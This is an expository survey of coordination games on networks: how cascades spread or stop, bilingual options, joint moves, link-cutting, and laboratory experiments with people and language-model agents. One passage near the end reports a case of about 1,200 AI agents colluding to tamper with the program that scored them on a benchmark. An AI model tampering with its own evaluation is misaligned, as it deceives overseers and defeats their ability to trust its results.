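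A general whose last message went unanswered thinks there is about an even chance that it got lost. Even if it did, only the deepest reasoners among the generals he might be paired with would hold back. If they make up less than about two thirds of those generals, the overall chance that the other general attacks is above two thirds, which is enough for him to attack too. Strzalecki proves that coordination survives even if some players reason without limit, as long as they are less than a third of the population and know it.

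This rescue depends on how level-0 players, who don't reason at all, act. If they never attack, there is an equilibrium in which no one at any level attacks.

Some evidence supports the idea of limited reasoning. Strzalecki describes an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which people played a version of the electronic mail game several times with changing partners. In the early rounds, everyone who had seen six or more messages went ahead. With repetition, people waited for more messages, until the number they wanted exceeded the maximum the experiment allowed. They may have learned that others reasoned more deeply than they had thought, or they may have had more time to think the game through. Kneeland's *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (2016) finds that models with limited reasoning also explain the main results of experiments on coordinated attacks, including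 differences between public and private information that equilibrium theory predicts incorrectly.

Players' beliefs about each other's depth of reasoning may matter more than their own depth. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four language models in games that required up to ten steps of reasoning, while comparable experiments with people test for at most about four. The models were accurate when given their opponent's depth of reasoning, and much less accurate when they had to infer it from past play.

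The failure to coordinate on the endless line also disappears when players reason to only a limited depth. If level-0 players take the risk, a level-k player takes it whenever they have belief of order k. For any fixed k, players become almost certain to have that belief in good conditions as they see further, on the line as well as on the grid. The impossibility result requires players' depth of reasoning to grow with the distance they can see.

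Doubt can spread without deep reasoning if people play often enough. In Steiner and Stewart's model, θ changes every period, and players see it exactly but never meet the same value twice. They judge each action by how it would have done in past games with similar values. Because everyone learns to invest when θ is above 1, investing looks good at values just below 1, and then at values just below those. Staying out spreads upwards from 0 in the same way. If players give equal weight to similar games with higher and lower values, the two regions meet at ½, as in the global game. Unequal weights would move the meeting point.

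On Morris's ring, one round of play has the same effect as one step of reasoning. Suppose player 1 always stays out and the other 19 players would invest if they did not think ahead. If they best-respond each round to what they have just seen, it takes ten rounds for everyone to stop investing. If they are instead all at level 4 and expect their neighbours to be at level 3, player 1 and the four nearest players on each side stay out from the start, and the rest follow within six rounds, so investment still collapses, but four rounds sooner.

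## When players can use both actions, move together or change neighbours

Ben followed Ana to the new format because he wanted to match his colleagues, could not choose them, could use only one format and decided alone. Relaxing any of these assumptions can change how far a cascade spreads.

### Keeping both formats at a cost

If Ben could keep both formats, he could match Ana without losing his match with Carla, but a second format usually has a cost. In *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2007), each player can adopt the old technology, the new one or, at an extra cost, both. A player with both, called bilingual, can coordinate with any neighbour. Two bilingual players use whichever technology gives them the higher payoff.

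Suppose Ana and the colleague to her left are the seed on an endless line, with Ben, Carla, Dan and others to her right. The payoffs are the usual 3 for matching on the new format and 2 on the old, and keeping both formats costs an employee 1.5 in total. Ben has one colleague on each format, so he earns 2 from the old format, 3 from the new one and 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5 from both, and he becomes bilingual. Carla can still exchange old-format files with Ben and Dan, which earns her 4. She would earn 3 from the new format and 3.5 from both, so she stays with the old one.

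The cascade stops at Ben because he keeps both formats. No link is mismatched, so Carla doesn't face the mismatch that would have made her switch. If nobody could use both formats, the new one would have taken over the whole line. The outcome depends on how much payoff a player loses by keeping both.

| Cost of keeping both | Ben | Carla | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both, then only the new | Both, then only the new | The new format takes over |
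| Between 1 and 2 | Both | Only the old | The cascade stops at Ben |
| Above 2 | Only the new | Only the new | The new format takes over |

When using both formats costs 0.5, Carla earns 4.5 from doing so, so she becomes bilingual too. Both of Ben's colleagues can then use the new format, so he drops the old one to save the cost. Employees along the line become bilingual in turn, and those behind them switch to using only the new format.

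Immorlica and colleagues found the same pattern more generally: an old technology sometimes survives only if the cost of using both lies in a narrow intermediate range. On the line, with a cost just below 2, the new format would spread past Carla only if its payoff were almost 4, twice that of the old one.

A low-cost bilingual option can also let an action spread through a network that would otherwise block it. In the endless hierarchy with two subordinates each, the new format fails to spread because a superior is only a third of a player's neighbours. With the bilingual option, a player whose superior has moved to the new format earns 4 from the old format and 7 minus the cost from using both. Once that player becomes bilingual, each subordinate earns 6 from the old format and 7 minus the cost from using both. If the cost is below 1, the subordinates become bilingual too, and the new format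 eventually takes over the hierarchy.

*A note on general epidemic region for infinite regular graphs* (Yu and Choi, 2019) gives the exact condition for action 1 to take over a tree in which everyone has Δ neighbours. In normalised payoffs, where using both actions lowers a player's payoff by r per neighbour, action 1 can take over if 2q + Δr ≤ 1. It can also take over if q is at most 1/Δ and r is at least q(Δ − 1)/Δ, because r is then too high for bilingual players to stop action 1 from spreading. As r approaches zero, the highest q at which action 1 can take over rises from 1/Δ to one half. The paper also proves that an action that can take over this tree can take over every other infinite network in which everyone has Δ neighbours.

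Cohesive groups still stop cascades, but they may now need a neighbouring group of bilingual players, who use both actions. Immorlica and colleagues proved that action 1 cannot take over if and only if a blocking structure remains whichever finite set of players we remove. This structure is a group that keeps action 0 and, in some cases, a bilingual group next to it. Each bilingual player needs enough neighbours in the first group to make using both actions worthwhile.

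### Why one threshold no longer ranks networks

With two actions, only a risk-dominant action can spread from a finite seed to an infinite network, apart from ties at q = ½. *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2010) shows that this limit can fail when players can also use both actions. In its example, the actions can be seen as two programming languages, A and B. Matching on A pays 11 and matching on B pays 10. In a mismatch, the A user gets 0 and the B user gets 3. The threshold for A is 10/18, which is above ½, so no finite group could spread A in the two-action game.

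| Cost of being bilingual, per link | Languages that can take over some network |
|---|---|
| Below 5/3 | Only A |
| Between 5/3 and 40/19 (about 2.1) | Both, on different networks |
| Above 40/19 | Only B |

If the cost is below 0.5 per link, A can spread along an ordinary line through the same wave of bilingual players as before. For costs up to 5/3, Oyama and Takahashi use a line where players also interact with those two steps away. Above 5/3, A cannot spread along any such line, so they build a network of two linked rows in which players have different kinds of neighbourhood.

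In the standard game, the contagion threshold ξ ranks all networks, because any action that can spread through one network can also spread through a network with a higher ξ. This ranking fails when players can be bilingual. When the cost of using both actions is between 5/3 and 40/19, A takes over one of Oyama and Takahashi's networks and B takes over another, so neither network can be ranked as more open to contagion.

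Two networks with the same ξ can also behave differently. Oyama and Takahashi compare the hierarchy with a ladder, made of two endless parallel lines with a rung between each pair of opposite players. Everyone has three neighbours except the player at the top of the hierarchy, and ξ is one third for both networks. In a version of their example, two players who match on action 0 get 6 each, and two who match on action 1 get 5 each. In a mismatch, the player on 1 gets 3 and the player on 0 gets nothing. The threshold for action 1 is 3/8, which is too high for it to spread through either network in the standard game. Being bilingual subtracts 4.5 from a player's total payoff.

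A player with one neighbour on action 1 and two on action 0 earns 12 from action 0, 11 from action 1 and 12.5 from using both, so the player becomes bilingual. In the hierarchy, this player's subordinates can still match all their neighbours on action 0, which earns them 18, so the cascade stops.

On the ladder, action 1 can spread from a seed of four players on two adjacent rungs. One player on the next rung first becomes bilingual, using both actions. The player opposite then has one neighbour on action 0, one on action 1 and one bilingual neighbour, and earns 12 from action 0, 12.5 from both and 13 from action 1. That player switches fully to action 1, the bilingual player follows, and action 1 spreads rung by rung. The bilingual player can trigger this switch because the next player to decide is also next to the seed, which never happens in the hierarchy.

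### Switching as a group

In the investment game, nobody wants to be the first to invest, because a lone investor loses 2 on every link. *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Reich, 2026) extends Morris's model by letting groups, such as friends or families, decide together. A group adopts action 1 if more than a share q of each member's neighbours would then play action 1, counting fellow members and earlier adopters.

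In the office with two teams of four and one link between them, suppose nobody is investing and Lena's team can decide together. If all four invest, Lena gains 3 from her teammates and loses 2 on her link with Omar, while each of the others gains 3. Everyone on the team gains overall, so they invest without any seed. Two members deciding together would not invest, because each would gain 1 from the other and lose at least 4 on their remaining links.

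Reich's measure of cohesion allows for such joint moves. A group of players is p-subgroup cohesive if every decision-making unit in it, including each single player, has at least one member with a share p or more of their neighbours in the group but outside the unit. That member has too many ties to the rest of the group to switch with the unit. Reich proved that members of a (1 − q)-subgroup cohesive group never adopt action 1, and that all other players do. If players can't decide jointly, the measure is the same as ordinary cohesion.

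In the investment game, 1 − q is one third. The eight employees together are not 1/3-subgroup cohesive, because Lena's team can act as a unit and each member has at most a quarter of their neighbours outside the team. Omar's team is 1/3-subgroup cohesive if its members decide one by one, so it never invests. If Omar's team could also decide jointly, it would invest too.

Allowing more groups to decide jointly never reduces adoption in this model. The effect of insularity, or how concentrated people's links are within a small set, depends on the threshold. Reich compares two networks, each with eight players split into two teams, where only the first team can decide jointly. In the more insular network, everyone has three quarters of their links inside their own team. In the other, four of the players have only five eighths of their links inside their team.

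| Threshold | Adopters in the more insular network | Adopters in the less insular network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 |

At 0.3, the first team adopts in both networks, but only the less insular network has enough links between teams for the second team to follow. At 0.7, the first team adopts only if its members have most of their links with each other. Reich proved that for any two networks that the paper's definition can rank by insularity, there is a cutoff such that the less insular network has at least as much adoption as the other below it and at most as much above it. This still holds if players' thresholds differ slightly, but can fail if they differ a lot.

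Reich sets the payoff from action 0 to zero whatever the neighbours do, which fits the investment game. In the file-format game, people who leave the old format together also lose the matches they had with each other on it. Reich's condition guarantees only that no member would want to go back alone in this game. A and B on the ring of eight meet the condition, but each earned 4 before they moved and 3 immediately afterwards.

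If everybody benefits whenever a neighbour takes action 1, joint moves favour the equilibrium with the most players on that action. Langtry and colleagues show that this is the only coalition-proof equilibrium, which roughly means that no group can agree on a better plan that its own members would stick to. They also show that players with foresight would reach it if they chose one at a time, in any order, whereas myopic players who start on action 0 stop at the equilibrium with the fewest players on action 1.

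### Players who prefer to differ

Suppose Mia wants to use the same format as Max, her only colleague, while Max wants to use a different one from hers. Max switches whenever they match, and Mia switches whenever they differ. This is matching pennies, which has an equilibrium only if players randomise. The argument that a cascade must stop fails here because Max gains by creating mismatches and Mia gains by removing them.

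*Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that contain both conformists, who choose action 1 when enough neighbours play it, and nonconformists, who choose it when few enough do. If all players are of one kind, an equilibrium always exists. In a mixed population, there is an equilibrium with every conformist on action 1 if each of them has at least a share q of its neighbours among the other conformists. No conformist then wants to switch, whatever the nonconformists do, and with the conformists' actions fixed, the nonconformists can always reach an equilibrium among themselves. For an equilibrium with all conformists on action 0, the share needed is 1 − q.

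Players may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose q is one half, and Mia now works with Max and with one member of each of two four-person teams. Everyone except Max is a conformist. If both teams use the same format, Mia uses it too, Max uses the other one, and nobody wants to change. If the teams start on different formats, neither team ever switches. Mia's two team contacts then always use different formats, so she keeps switching to match Max, and he keeps switching to differ from her.

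To rule this out, Arditti and colleagues add a condition called indecomposability. It requires that, however the conformists are split between the two actions, with at least one on each, some conformist wants to switch even if all its nonconformist neighbours play its current action. When both conditions hold, some sequence of best responses, one player at a time, leads from any starting point to an equilibrium in which all conformists play the same action. If players revise in random order and break ties at random, they will eventually follow such a sequence. A single team of four, with Max attached to one member, meets both conditions at q = ½. The two teams with Mia between them fail indecomposability, because each team can keep its own format indefinitely.

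### Cutting a link instead of switching

On a fixed network, Ben can end his mismatch with Ana only by changing his format. In *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (Jackson and Watts, 2001), players can also cut links, or add new ones if both players agree, and each link has a cost for both players it connects.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan stand in a line, each player pays 1.5 per link, and Ana has permanently moved to the new format. If Ben does nothing, he earns 2 from Carla and pays 3 for his two links, a net loss of 1. If he switches format, he breaks even. If he cuts his link with Ana, he earns 2 and pays 1.5, a net gain of 0.5. He therefore cuts the link and keeps the old format, so Carla never has a mismatch to respond to.

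At a link cost of 0.5, Ben would earn 2 by switching and 1.5 by cutting, so he switches. But his link with Carla is now mismatched and earns him nothing, so he would gain by cutting it. If he does so before Carla reconsiders her format, the cascade ends with him, leaving two separate pairs, each matched on its own format.

Cutting links does not always protect the existing convention. Jackson and Watts point out that a deviator whose neighbours leave can form links with others who play the same action, so changes build up and persist more easily. When errors are rare, several outcomes can be stochastically stable, including some in which the prevailing action is neither risk-dominant nor payoff-dominant.

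In *Network formation and social coordination* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005), players can form links without the other player's consent, and the long-run outcome depends on the cost of forming a link. Below a certain cost, players coordinate on the risk-dominant action, and above it they coordinate on the payoff-dominant one. Players have less need for the safety of the risk-dominant action when they can avoid linking to those who would choose a different action from theirs.

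Fixed links therefore help keep a cascade going. When nobody can cut a mismatched link, the mismatch lasts until one of the two players changes action, and that change may create new mismatches with other neighbours who cannot leave either. A player forced to deviate also stays in contact with neighbours who would rather cut the link. The thresholds in earlier sections assume that this contact continues, so they may overstate how far a single deviation spreads when players can easily leave.

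## Experiments with people

*Experiments with Network Formation* (Corbae and Duffy, 2007) is the closest laboratory test of how one deviation spreads. Corbae and Duffy put students into groups of four and had a computer play the deviating action for one member of each group. They used three networks, and the theory predicts a different result for each.

### One forced player among four

In each round, a player chooses X or Y and plays it against every neighbour. X earns 60 cents against X and nothing against Y, while Y earns 35 cents against either, so the game is a stag hunt in which X is the stag and Y is the hare. A player's payoff is the average across neighbours, so having more neighbours does not by itself raise it.

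Once the network is in place, the computer picks one of the four players at random and plays Y for that player in all five rounds. The others know this will happen but not to which player, and they see only their own neighbours' choices.

Suppose a share p of a player's neighbours play Y. Then X earns 60 × (1 − p) and Y earns 35, so Y is better when

60 × (1 − p) < 35, or p > 25/60 = 5/12

The switching threshold for Y is therefore 5/12. Since that is below one half, Y is risk-dominant, while X is payoff-dominant.

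- **Two separate pairs.** The forced player's partner has its only neighbour on Y, so it switches. The other pair has no link to them and stays on X.
- **A ring.** Each neighbour of the forced player has half of its neighbours on Y, which is more than 5/12, so both switch. The fourth player then has two neighbours on Y and switches too.
- **Everyone linked.** Each of the others has one neighbour in three on Y, which is less than 5/12, so nobody follows.

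The fourth player on the ring can do better by switching at the same time as its neighbours. If both neighbours played X in the first round, the forced player must be the one opposite, so both neighbours are about to switch. A player who works this out moves to Y with them in the second round. One who only best-responds to the first round plays X again and earns nothing.

The table gives earnings over five rounds, in cents, if everyone who is free to choose opens with X and reasons this way.

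| Network | Forced player | Each neighbour of the forced player | Each remaining player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 175 | 140 | 300 | 228.75 |
| Ring | 175 | 170 | 200 | 178.75 |
| Everyone linked | 175 | 200 | – | 193.75 |

In pairs, the forced player's partner earns nothing in the first round and 35 in each of the other four, but the other pair is unaffected. When everyone is linked, the deviation doesn't spread, but the other three players each keep a mismatched link and earn 40 per round instead of 60. Earnings in the ring are barely higher than the 175 guaranteed by playing Y from the start.

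### What the players did

The 96 participants, all students at the University of Pittsburgh, formed 24 groups of four. Corbae and Duffy imposed the network in the first game, with eight groups on each of three networks. Their *Technical and Data Appendix* (2007) prints every choice, so readers can count how many of the 24 free players on each network chose Y in each round.

| Network | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Predicted for round 5 |
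|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Ring | 9 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 24 |
| Everyone linked | 9 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 0 |

Play ended close to the prediction in the pairs and on the ring, but not in the fully linked groups, where more than half of the free players finished on Y.

Miscoordination began in the first round, when 23 of the 72 free players chose Y. Each free player faced one forced player among three others, so any given neighbour was forced with probability one third. If all the free players open with X, X therefore earns 40 on average in the first round on any of the three networks, against 35 for Y. But a player who thinks that each free neighbour has more than a one-in-eight chance of opening with Y expects less than 35 from X. Nearly a third of the free players did open with Y, so Y was the better choice for the first round alone, though opening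 with X could still raise later earnings by encouraging others to stay on it.

In a fully linked group of four, one player choosing Y is not enough to make the others switch, but two are. Each of the remaining two players then has two of their three neighbours on Y, well above the threshold.

In eight groups, every free player opened with X. These groups allow a cleaner test because the forced player was the only initial deviator. Four of them were arranged in pairs, two on the ring and two with everyone linked. In the pairs, the forced player's partner always ended on Y, and no other free player did. On the ring, five of the six free players ended on Y. In the fully linked groups, none of the six ever chose Y. The sample is small, but the results match the threshold's prediction almost exactly. In the other six fully linked groups, at least one free player opened with Y, and in five of those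 groups at least two free players ended on Y.

People also switched more slowly than the theory predicts. On one of the two rings where every player who was free to choose started with X, nobody switched until the fourth round, and one player never switched.

The data for the one group in pairs where Y took over both pairs may be a misprint, because the appendix gives exactly the same choices for one of the ring groups. Without the possibly misprinted group, the count for pairs in the last round would be 7 of 21, as the theory predicts.

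### The same payoffs without a forced player

Y could also have spread on the ring because people disliked the risk of X, regardless of who was forced. Corbae and Duffy's earlier paper, *Contagion: An Experimental Study* (2000), helps to rule this out. They imposed the network throughout and changed the payoffs partway, so that the payoff-dominant action was also risk-dominant before the change but not after it.

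*Economic Networks in the Laboratory* (Kosfeld, 2004) describes a 2002 version with groups of four. For the first ten rounds, the better action was also the less risky one, and all but one group settled on it. For the next ten, the payoffs made the other action risk-dominant. The seven groups with no forced player stayed on the better action, whatever their network. In groups where one player was forced to take the other action, play moved towards it on the ring and in the pairs, but less so when everyone was linked.

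So the risk-dominant action did not displace an established convention within ten rounds unless someone kept playing it. These groups had also had ten rounds to get used to the better action, whereas the players in the later experiment met the forced player in their first game, before they had formed a shared habit.

### Which neighbours people chose afterwards

After the first game, players in the later experiment could choose their own links. Each player ticked the names of the people they wanted as neighbours, and two players were linked if each had ticked the other. The computer then picked a new forced player, and the group played five more rounds. Half of the groups did this four times and the other half eight times, so there were 48 choices of network for each starting network.

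Groups that had started in pairs formed pairs again 77 per cent of the time, either as two complete pairs (50 per cent) or as one pair with the other two players unlinked (27 per cent). All eight of these groups ended the session in two complete pairs. Groups that had started on a ring formed another ring only 2 per cent of the time and formed pairs 25 per cent of the time. Groups that had started fully linked never formed that network again and formed pairs 30 per cent of the time.

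Pairs should last because a player who drops their only link earns 35 per round, or 175 in all, instead of an expected 228.75. But in a fully linked group, a player gains by dropping one link.

If players 1 and 3 end the link between them, player 1's expected earnings rise from 193.75 to 203.75, but the group loses its protection, since a deviation by player 2 or player 4 now converts everybody. When player 3 is forced to play Y, players 2 and 4 each have only one neighbour in three on Y, so they stay on X and player 1 earns the full 60 per round from them. When player 2 is forced, players 1 and 3 each have one of their two neighbours on Y and switch, and player 4 follows because all three of its neighbours are then on Y. Corbae and Duffy compare this to free-riding, because player 1 benefits when others put up with a mismatch that it has avoided.

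The comparison between networks somewhat favours pairs, however, because they are easier to form than a ring or a full network. Two pairs need only four matching ticks, while a full network needs all twelve. In Corbae and Duffy's simulation of players who tick names at random, two pairs form 5 per cent of the time, a ring 1 per cent and a full network almost never. Ease of formation therefore explains part of the difference, but not the 50 per cent among groups that began in pairs.

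The starting network also affected how people played later, at least in the longer sessions. In the nine-game sessions, free players with links opened with X 91 per cent of the time if they had started in pairs and 47 per cent if they had started fully linked. In the five-game sessions, the figures were 92 and 87 per cent. In one of the nine-game groups that started fully linked, every linked player chose Y in every round of the last six games. Another settled into pairs in the fifth game and stayed in them.

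### A run that spreads from bank to bank

Duffy, Karadimitropoulou and Parravano (2018), in *Financial Contagion in the Laboratory*, tested the same idea with bank depositors. Their experiment follows a model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale in which banks hold deposits in one another. Each group of eight people had four banks, A to D, with two depositors each. In every round, the computer forced one depositor at bank A to withdraw, and the other seven decided simultaneously whether to withdraw or keep their money in.

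The experiment had a two-by-two design that varied the network and the liquidation rate. In the incomplete network, each bank held deposits in one other: A in B, B in C, C in D and D in A. In the complete network, each bank spread its deposits over all three others. The liquidation rate, the share of a long-term investment that a bank recovers if it must sell early, was either 20 or 40 per cent. Eleven groups played 30 rounds of each combination, 352 people in all, and the computer randomly reassigned people to banks before every round.

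If one depositor at a bank withdraws, the other loses her whole deposit of 100 by keeping it in, so she should withdraw too. Bank A therefore loses both of its depositors. In the incomplete network, this affects bank D first, because D has money in A. At the low liquidation rate, a depositor at D loses 83 if she keeps her money in, even if the other depositor at D does the same, and 24 if she withdraws, so both should withdraw. This puts the depositors at C in the same position, and then those at B.

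The table shows this choice for each combination when both depositors at a connected bank A withdraw, nobody else at the connected banks does, and the other depositor at one's own bank keeps her money in. Payoffs are gains or losses on the deposit of 100.

| Network | Liquidation rate | Keep | Withdraw | Failures among the other three banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 20% | −83 | −24 | About 2.5 on average |
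| Incomplete | 40% | 34 | −12 | Average fell towards 0.5 |
| Complete | 20% | 25 | −17 | 0 or 1 in five groups, often all three in six |
| Complete | 40% | 88 | −6 | Mostly 0 or 1 |

A run on every bank is the only equilibrium in the first row. In the other three, the run can stop at bank A or reach every bank, depending on what depositors expect. A general run is risk-dominant in all four rows, but people usually avoided it at the higher liquidation rate, so risk dominance alone would have predicted those results badly.

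The complete network with the low liquidation rate resembles Corbae and Duffy's fully linked groups. If her fellow depositor keeps her money in, a depositor at B, C or D does better to keep hers in as long as no more than three people withdraw at the connected banks. Bank A already accounts for two of those withdrawals, so keeping her money in is still the better choice if one depositor elsewhere withdraws, but not if two do. About half of the eleven groups had general runs, and those groups kept having them. In both experiments, linking everyone made it possible to contain the deviation, but whether a group did so depended on how many other people deviated out of caution.

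At the low rate, the odds that a depositor withdrew were 3.5 times as high in the incomplete network as in the complete one, and 2.8 times as high after Duffy and colleagues allowed for what happened in the previous round. The odds were also twice as high when everyone at the connected banks had withdrawn in the previous round as when nobody had.

Nobody in this experiment saw a withdrawal before deciding, so within a round the run could spread only through expectations. It still followed the links in the incomplete network with the low rate, where depositors at D were the least likely to wait, followed by those at C and then those at B. Duffy and colleagues found no such order in the other three treatments. A depositor at D needs to think only about bank A, while one at B has to think through A, D and C in turn. We would therefore expect this pattern if some people reason only a few steps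 ahead, though people may also feel safer when they are further from the trouble.

Unlike in the standard model, links in the experiment's incomplete network run in one direction, because D has money in A but A has none in D. Morris's proof that only a risk-dominant action can spread from a finite seed does not cover such networks.

### Networks in which nobody has to deviate

Most other experiments let every player choose freely and look at which action the group settles on. They test the prediction that groups on networks such as the ring settle on the risk-dominant action in the long run.

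The first experiment, by Claudia Keser, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Siegfried Berninghaus in 1998, seemed to confirm it. According to Kosfeld, groups of eight on a ring, each playing with two neighbours for 20 rounds, moved to the risk-dominant action. People in separate groups of three also had two neighbours each, but they moved to the payoff-dominant action.

Best responses cannot explain that difference. When the safe action is risk-dominant, a player's best response is to choose it if one of their two neighbours does, in a group of three just as on a ring. If one member of a group of three starts on the safe action and everyone best-responds at the same time, the other two switch to it in the next round while the first leaves it. In the round after that, all three play it. Groups of three should therefore be very easy to convert to the safe action. Yet Corbae and Duffy report that only about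 10 per cent of the three-person groups in a later experiment by the same researchers settled on it.

A likely explanation is that people in small groups are patient. Someone who keeps playing the better action while the other two hesitate loses money for a round or two but may bring them back to it. On a ring, a patient player also influences two people, but each of them has another neighbour who may be influencing them towards the worse action.

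In the later experiment, from 2002, Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser also showed that the outcome depends heavily on payoffs. When they made the better action less risky, most groups on the ring settled on it. They then gave every player four neighbours, either on a ring or on a grid whose opposite edges were joined. The risk-dominant action prevailed more often on the grid, although participants had identical instructions and did not know which network they were on.

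Morris's contagion thresholds, one half for a line and one quarter for this kind of grid, imply the opposite, that a risk-dominant action should spread from a small seed more easily on the ring. But these thresholds apply when everyone outside the seed starts on the other action, and the players in the experiment started on a mixture. The researchers suggested that individual choices changed more often on the grid, which gave people more reason to play safe.

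Kene Boun My, Marc Willinger and Anthony Ziegelmeyer used eight players in both treatments, linking everyone in one and arranging them in a ring in the other, which removed a weakness of the 1998 comparison. Kosfeld reports that the network made no significant difference in this experiment. But Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, report that the risk-dominant action won more often on the ring, particularly when the payoffs favoured it more strongly, although many rings still settled on the better action. They add that the most common choice in the first round strongly influenced which action a group ended up with.

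### Clusters and short cuts

Alessandra Cassar tested networks that look more like real friendships. Groups of 18 played a stag hunt for about 80 rounds on a ring, a random network or a "small-world" network, which is a ring with a few links rewired to random players. Kosfeld reports that groups on the small-world network almost always settled on the better action, and did so fastest. Groups on the other two networks settled on it more than 60 per cent of the time.

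Cassar attributed the advantage of small-world networks over random ones to clustering, since a player's neighbours in a small world are often linked to each other. Antonioni and colleagues tested this directly with an equivalent game. In each of four sessions, 20 people played 30 rounds on each of four networks, and every player had five neighbours. Two of the networks were random, and the other two had four groups of five, in which each player was linked to everyone else in the group and to one person outside it.

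In the clustered network, each group is 4/5-cohesive, so best-responding players could sustain two conventions at once under a wide range of payoffs. The researchers simulated best-responding players, with 70 per cent starting on the better action, and chose the payoffs that made behaviour differ most between the two kinds of network. In these simulations, the clustered network favoured the better action more than the other network did.

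Unlike the simulated players, most people chose the better action in every round on both kinds of network. They did so slightly more often on the random network, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clustering alone therefore seems unlikely to explain Cassar's result. When Antonioni and colleagues replaced best responses with the rule people had followed, their simulations matched the experiment.

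In another experiment, with networks of six players, most groups coordinated on the better action whatever the shape of the network. Groups that had already played the game once did so very quickly.

### How often people best-respond

Corbae and Duffy found that free players chose the best response at least 75 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between starting networks. For groups that started in pairs, the data were consistent with a rate of at least 90 per cent. The players earned between 82 and 95 per cent of what they would have earned with perfect play.

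Corbae and Duffy used a stricter standard than the best response of earlier sections. They assumed that once a partner has played Y, the pair will stay on Y for good. In one unforced pair, the first player chose Y and then X four times, while the partner played X, Y, X, Y, X. Corbae and Duffy count none of the first player's five choices as a best response. By the simpler rule, which compares each choice with the partner's previous one, two of the last four were correct. Both players finished on X, partly because the first player ignored both rules.

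Other experiments suggest that the network affects how people decide as well as what they should decide. In the experiment by Boun My and colleagues, best responses to the previous round described average behaviour well when everyone was linked, but a form of imitation fitted better on the ring. Imitation cannot explain the results of Antonioni and colleagues in the same way, because their participants saw how many neighbours had chosen each action but not what those neighbours had earned, so they could not copy the most successful neighbour.

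People may also repeat whatever has worked for them. Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel ran a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which 18 people on a ring each had four neighbours. According to Kosfeld, they found that participants mostly repeated their own successful choices and did not copy successful neighbours. The prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination game, so this is only indirect evidence about how mismatches spread.

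### What small groups and short games leave open

In a group of four, one forced player is a quarter of the population and nobody is more than two links away. On a ring of four, the spread is over by the third round. On a ring of 100, best-responding players would need 51 rounds to convert everyone, and five rounds would reach only eight players besides the forced one. If a few people in the larger ring held out for several rounds, as some did in Pittsburgh, the delays would add up, and two patient neighbours might stop the cascade.

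Full linking also protects larger groups better. In a fully linked group of 100, one forced player is about 1 per cent of anyone's neighbours, and about 42 people would have to play Y before Y became the better choice. In a group of four, two would be enough. The cautious first-round choices that undid most of the fully linked groups might therefore do less harm in a large group, unless caution is as common there. In the Pittsburgh groups, 9 of the 24 fully linked free players (38 per cent) opened with Y, and the same share would put a large group close to the tipping point.

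None of these experiments put a forced deviator into a large grid, a hierarchy or a random network, so they leave some of the main theoretical predictions untested. These include Morris's ranking of networks by contagion threshold and the sudden jump from tiny cascades to enormous ones in random networks. Experiments of 20 or even 80 rounds also can't show much about predictions for the very long run.

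When small groups play repeatedly, people also have a reason to think beyond the next round, because one player in a group of three can influence everybody by holding out for the better action. In a large network, that player influences only a handful of neighbours and has little effect on the rest, so the success of small groups may overstate how well larger ones would coordinate.

Some evidence suggests that network size matters when people also have to work out which action is correct. *Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants shared a goal but had only noisy, local information. They agreed on the correct action less often in larger networks with fewer local links, where small groups kept the wrong belief.

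## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent makes each choice by sending a written description of its situation to a language model and acting on the reply. Companies now run such agents in groups, and a group can fail to coordinate even if every agent works well alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as three ways groups of AI systems can fail, and includes network effects among the factors that raise the risk.

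Agents can also coordinate on something harmful. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the program that scored them on a benchmark.

Most experiments on conventions among AI agents use a different game from the one in earlier sections, so they test the theory only indirectly.

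### The naming game

In the naming game, a computer repeatedly picks two agents, and each proposes a word without seeing the other's. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Before choosing, an agent sees a record of its last few interactions, but not who its partner is. The agents earn nothing extra if the whole population agrees.

An agent in these experiments meets one partner at a time and responds to what it remembers, which may be out of date, whereas a player in the standard model faces all its neighbours at once. The language model gives each word some probability instead of following an exact best-response rule, and that probability can depend on the wording of the prompt and on the words themselves as well as on the points.

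A match earns the same number of points whichever word is used, so with two words this is a pure coordination game with a threshold of one half. If an agent cared only about points, remembered five interactions and expected its next partner to resemble the last five, it would say the word it had heard at least three times.

A population of such agents is easier to overturn than a threshold of one half suggests. Suppose everyone uses the old word except for some committed agents, the forced deviators of earlier sections, who always say a new one. Now and then an ordinary agent happens to hear the new word in three of its last five interactions. It switches, and others then hear the new word more often. Let p be the share of committed agents and x the chance that a randomly chosen agent says the new word. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, x settles where

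x = p + (1 − p) × (chance that at least three of five words heard are new)

If p is below about 16.5 per cent, x stays low. If p is higher, x rises until everyone uses the new word. A minority can therefore get everyone to adopt its word even if no agent prefers either word. Agents with no preference would be exactly as easy to switch back to the old word, but language-model agents often are not.

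### When anyone can meet anyone

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied well-mixed populations of agents. The agents settled on shared words without central direction, and committed minorities could then overturn those words. The smallest share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model. In a comparable experiment with people in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues put this share at about 25 per cent.

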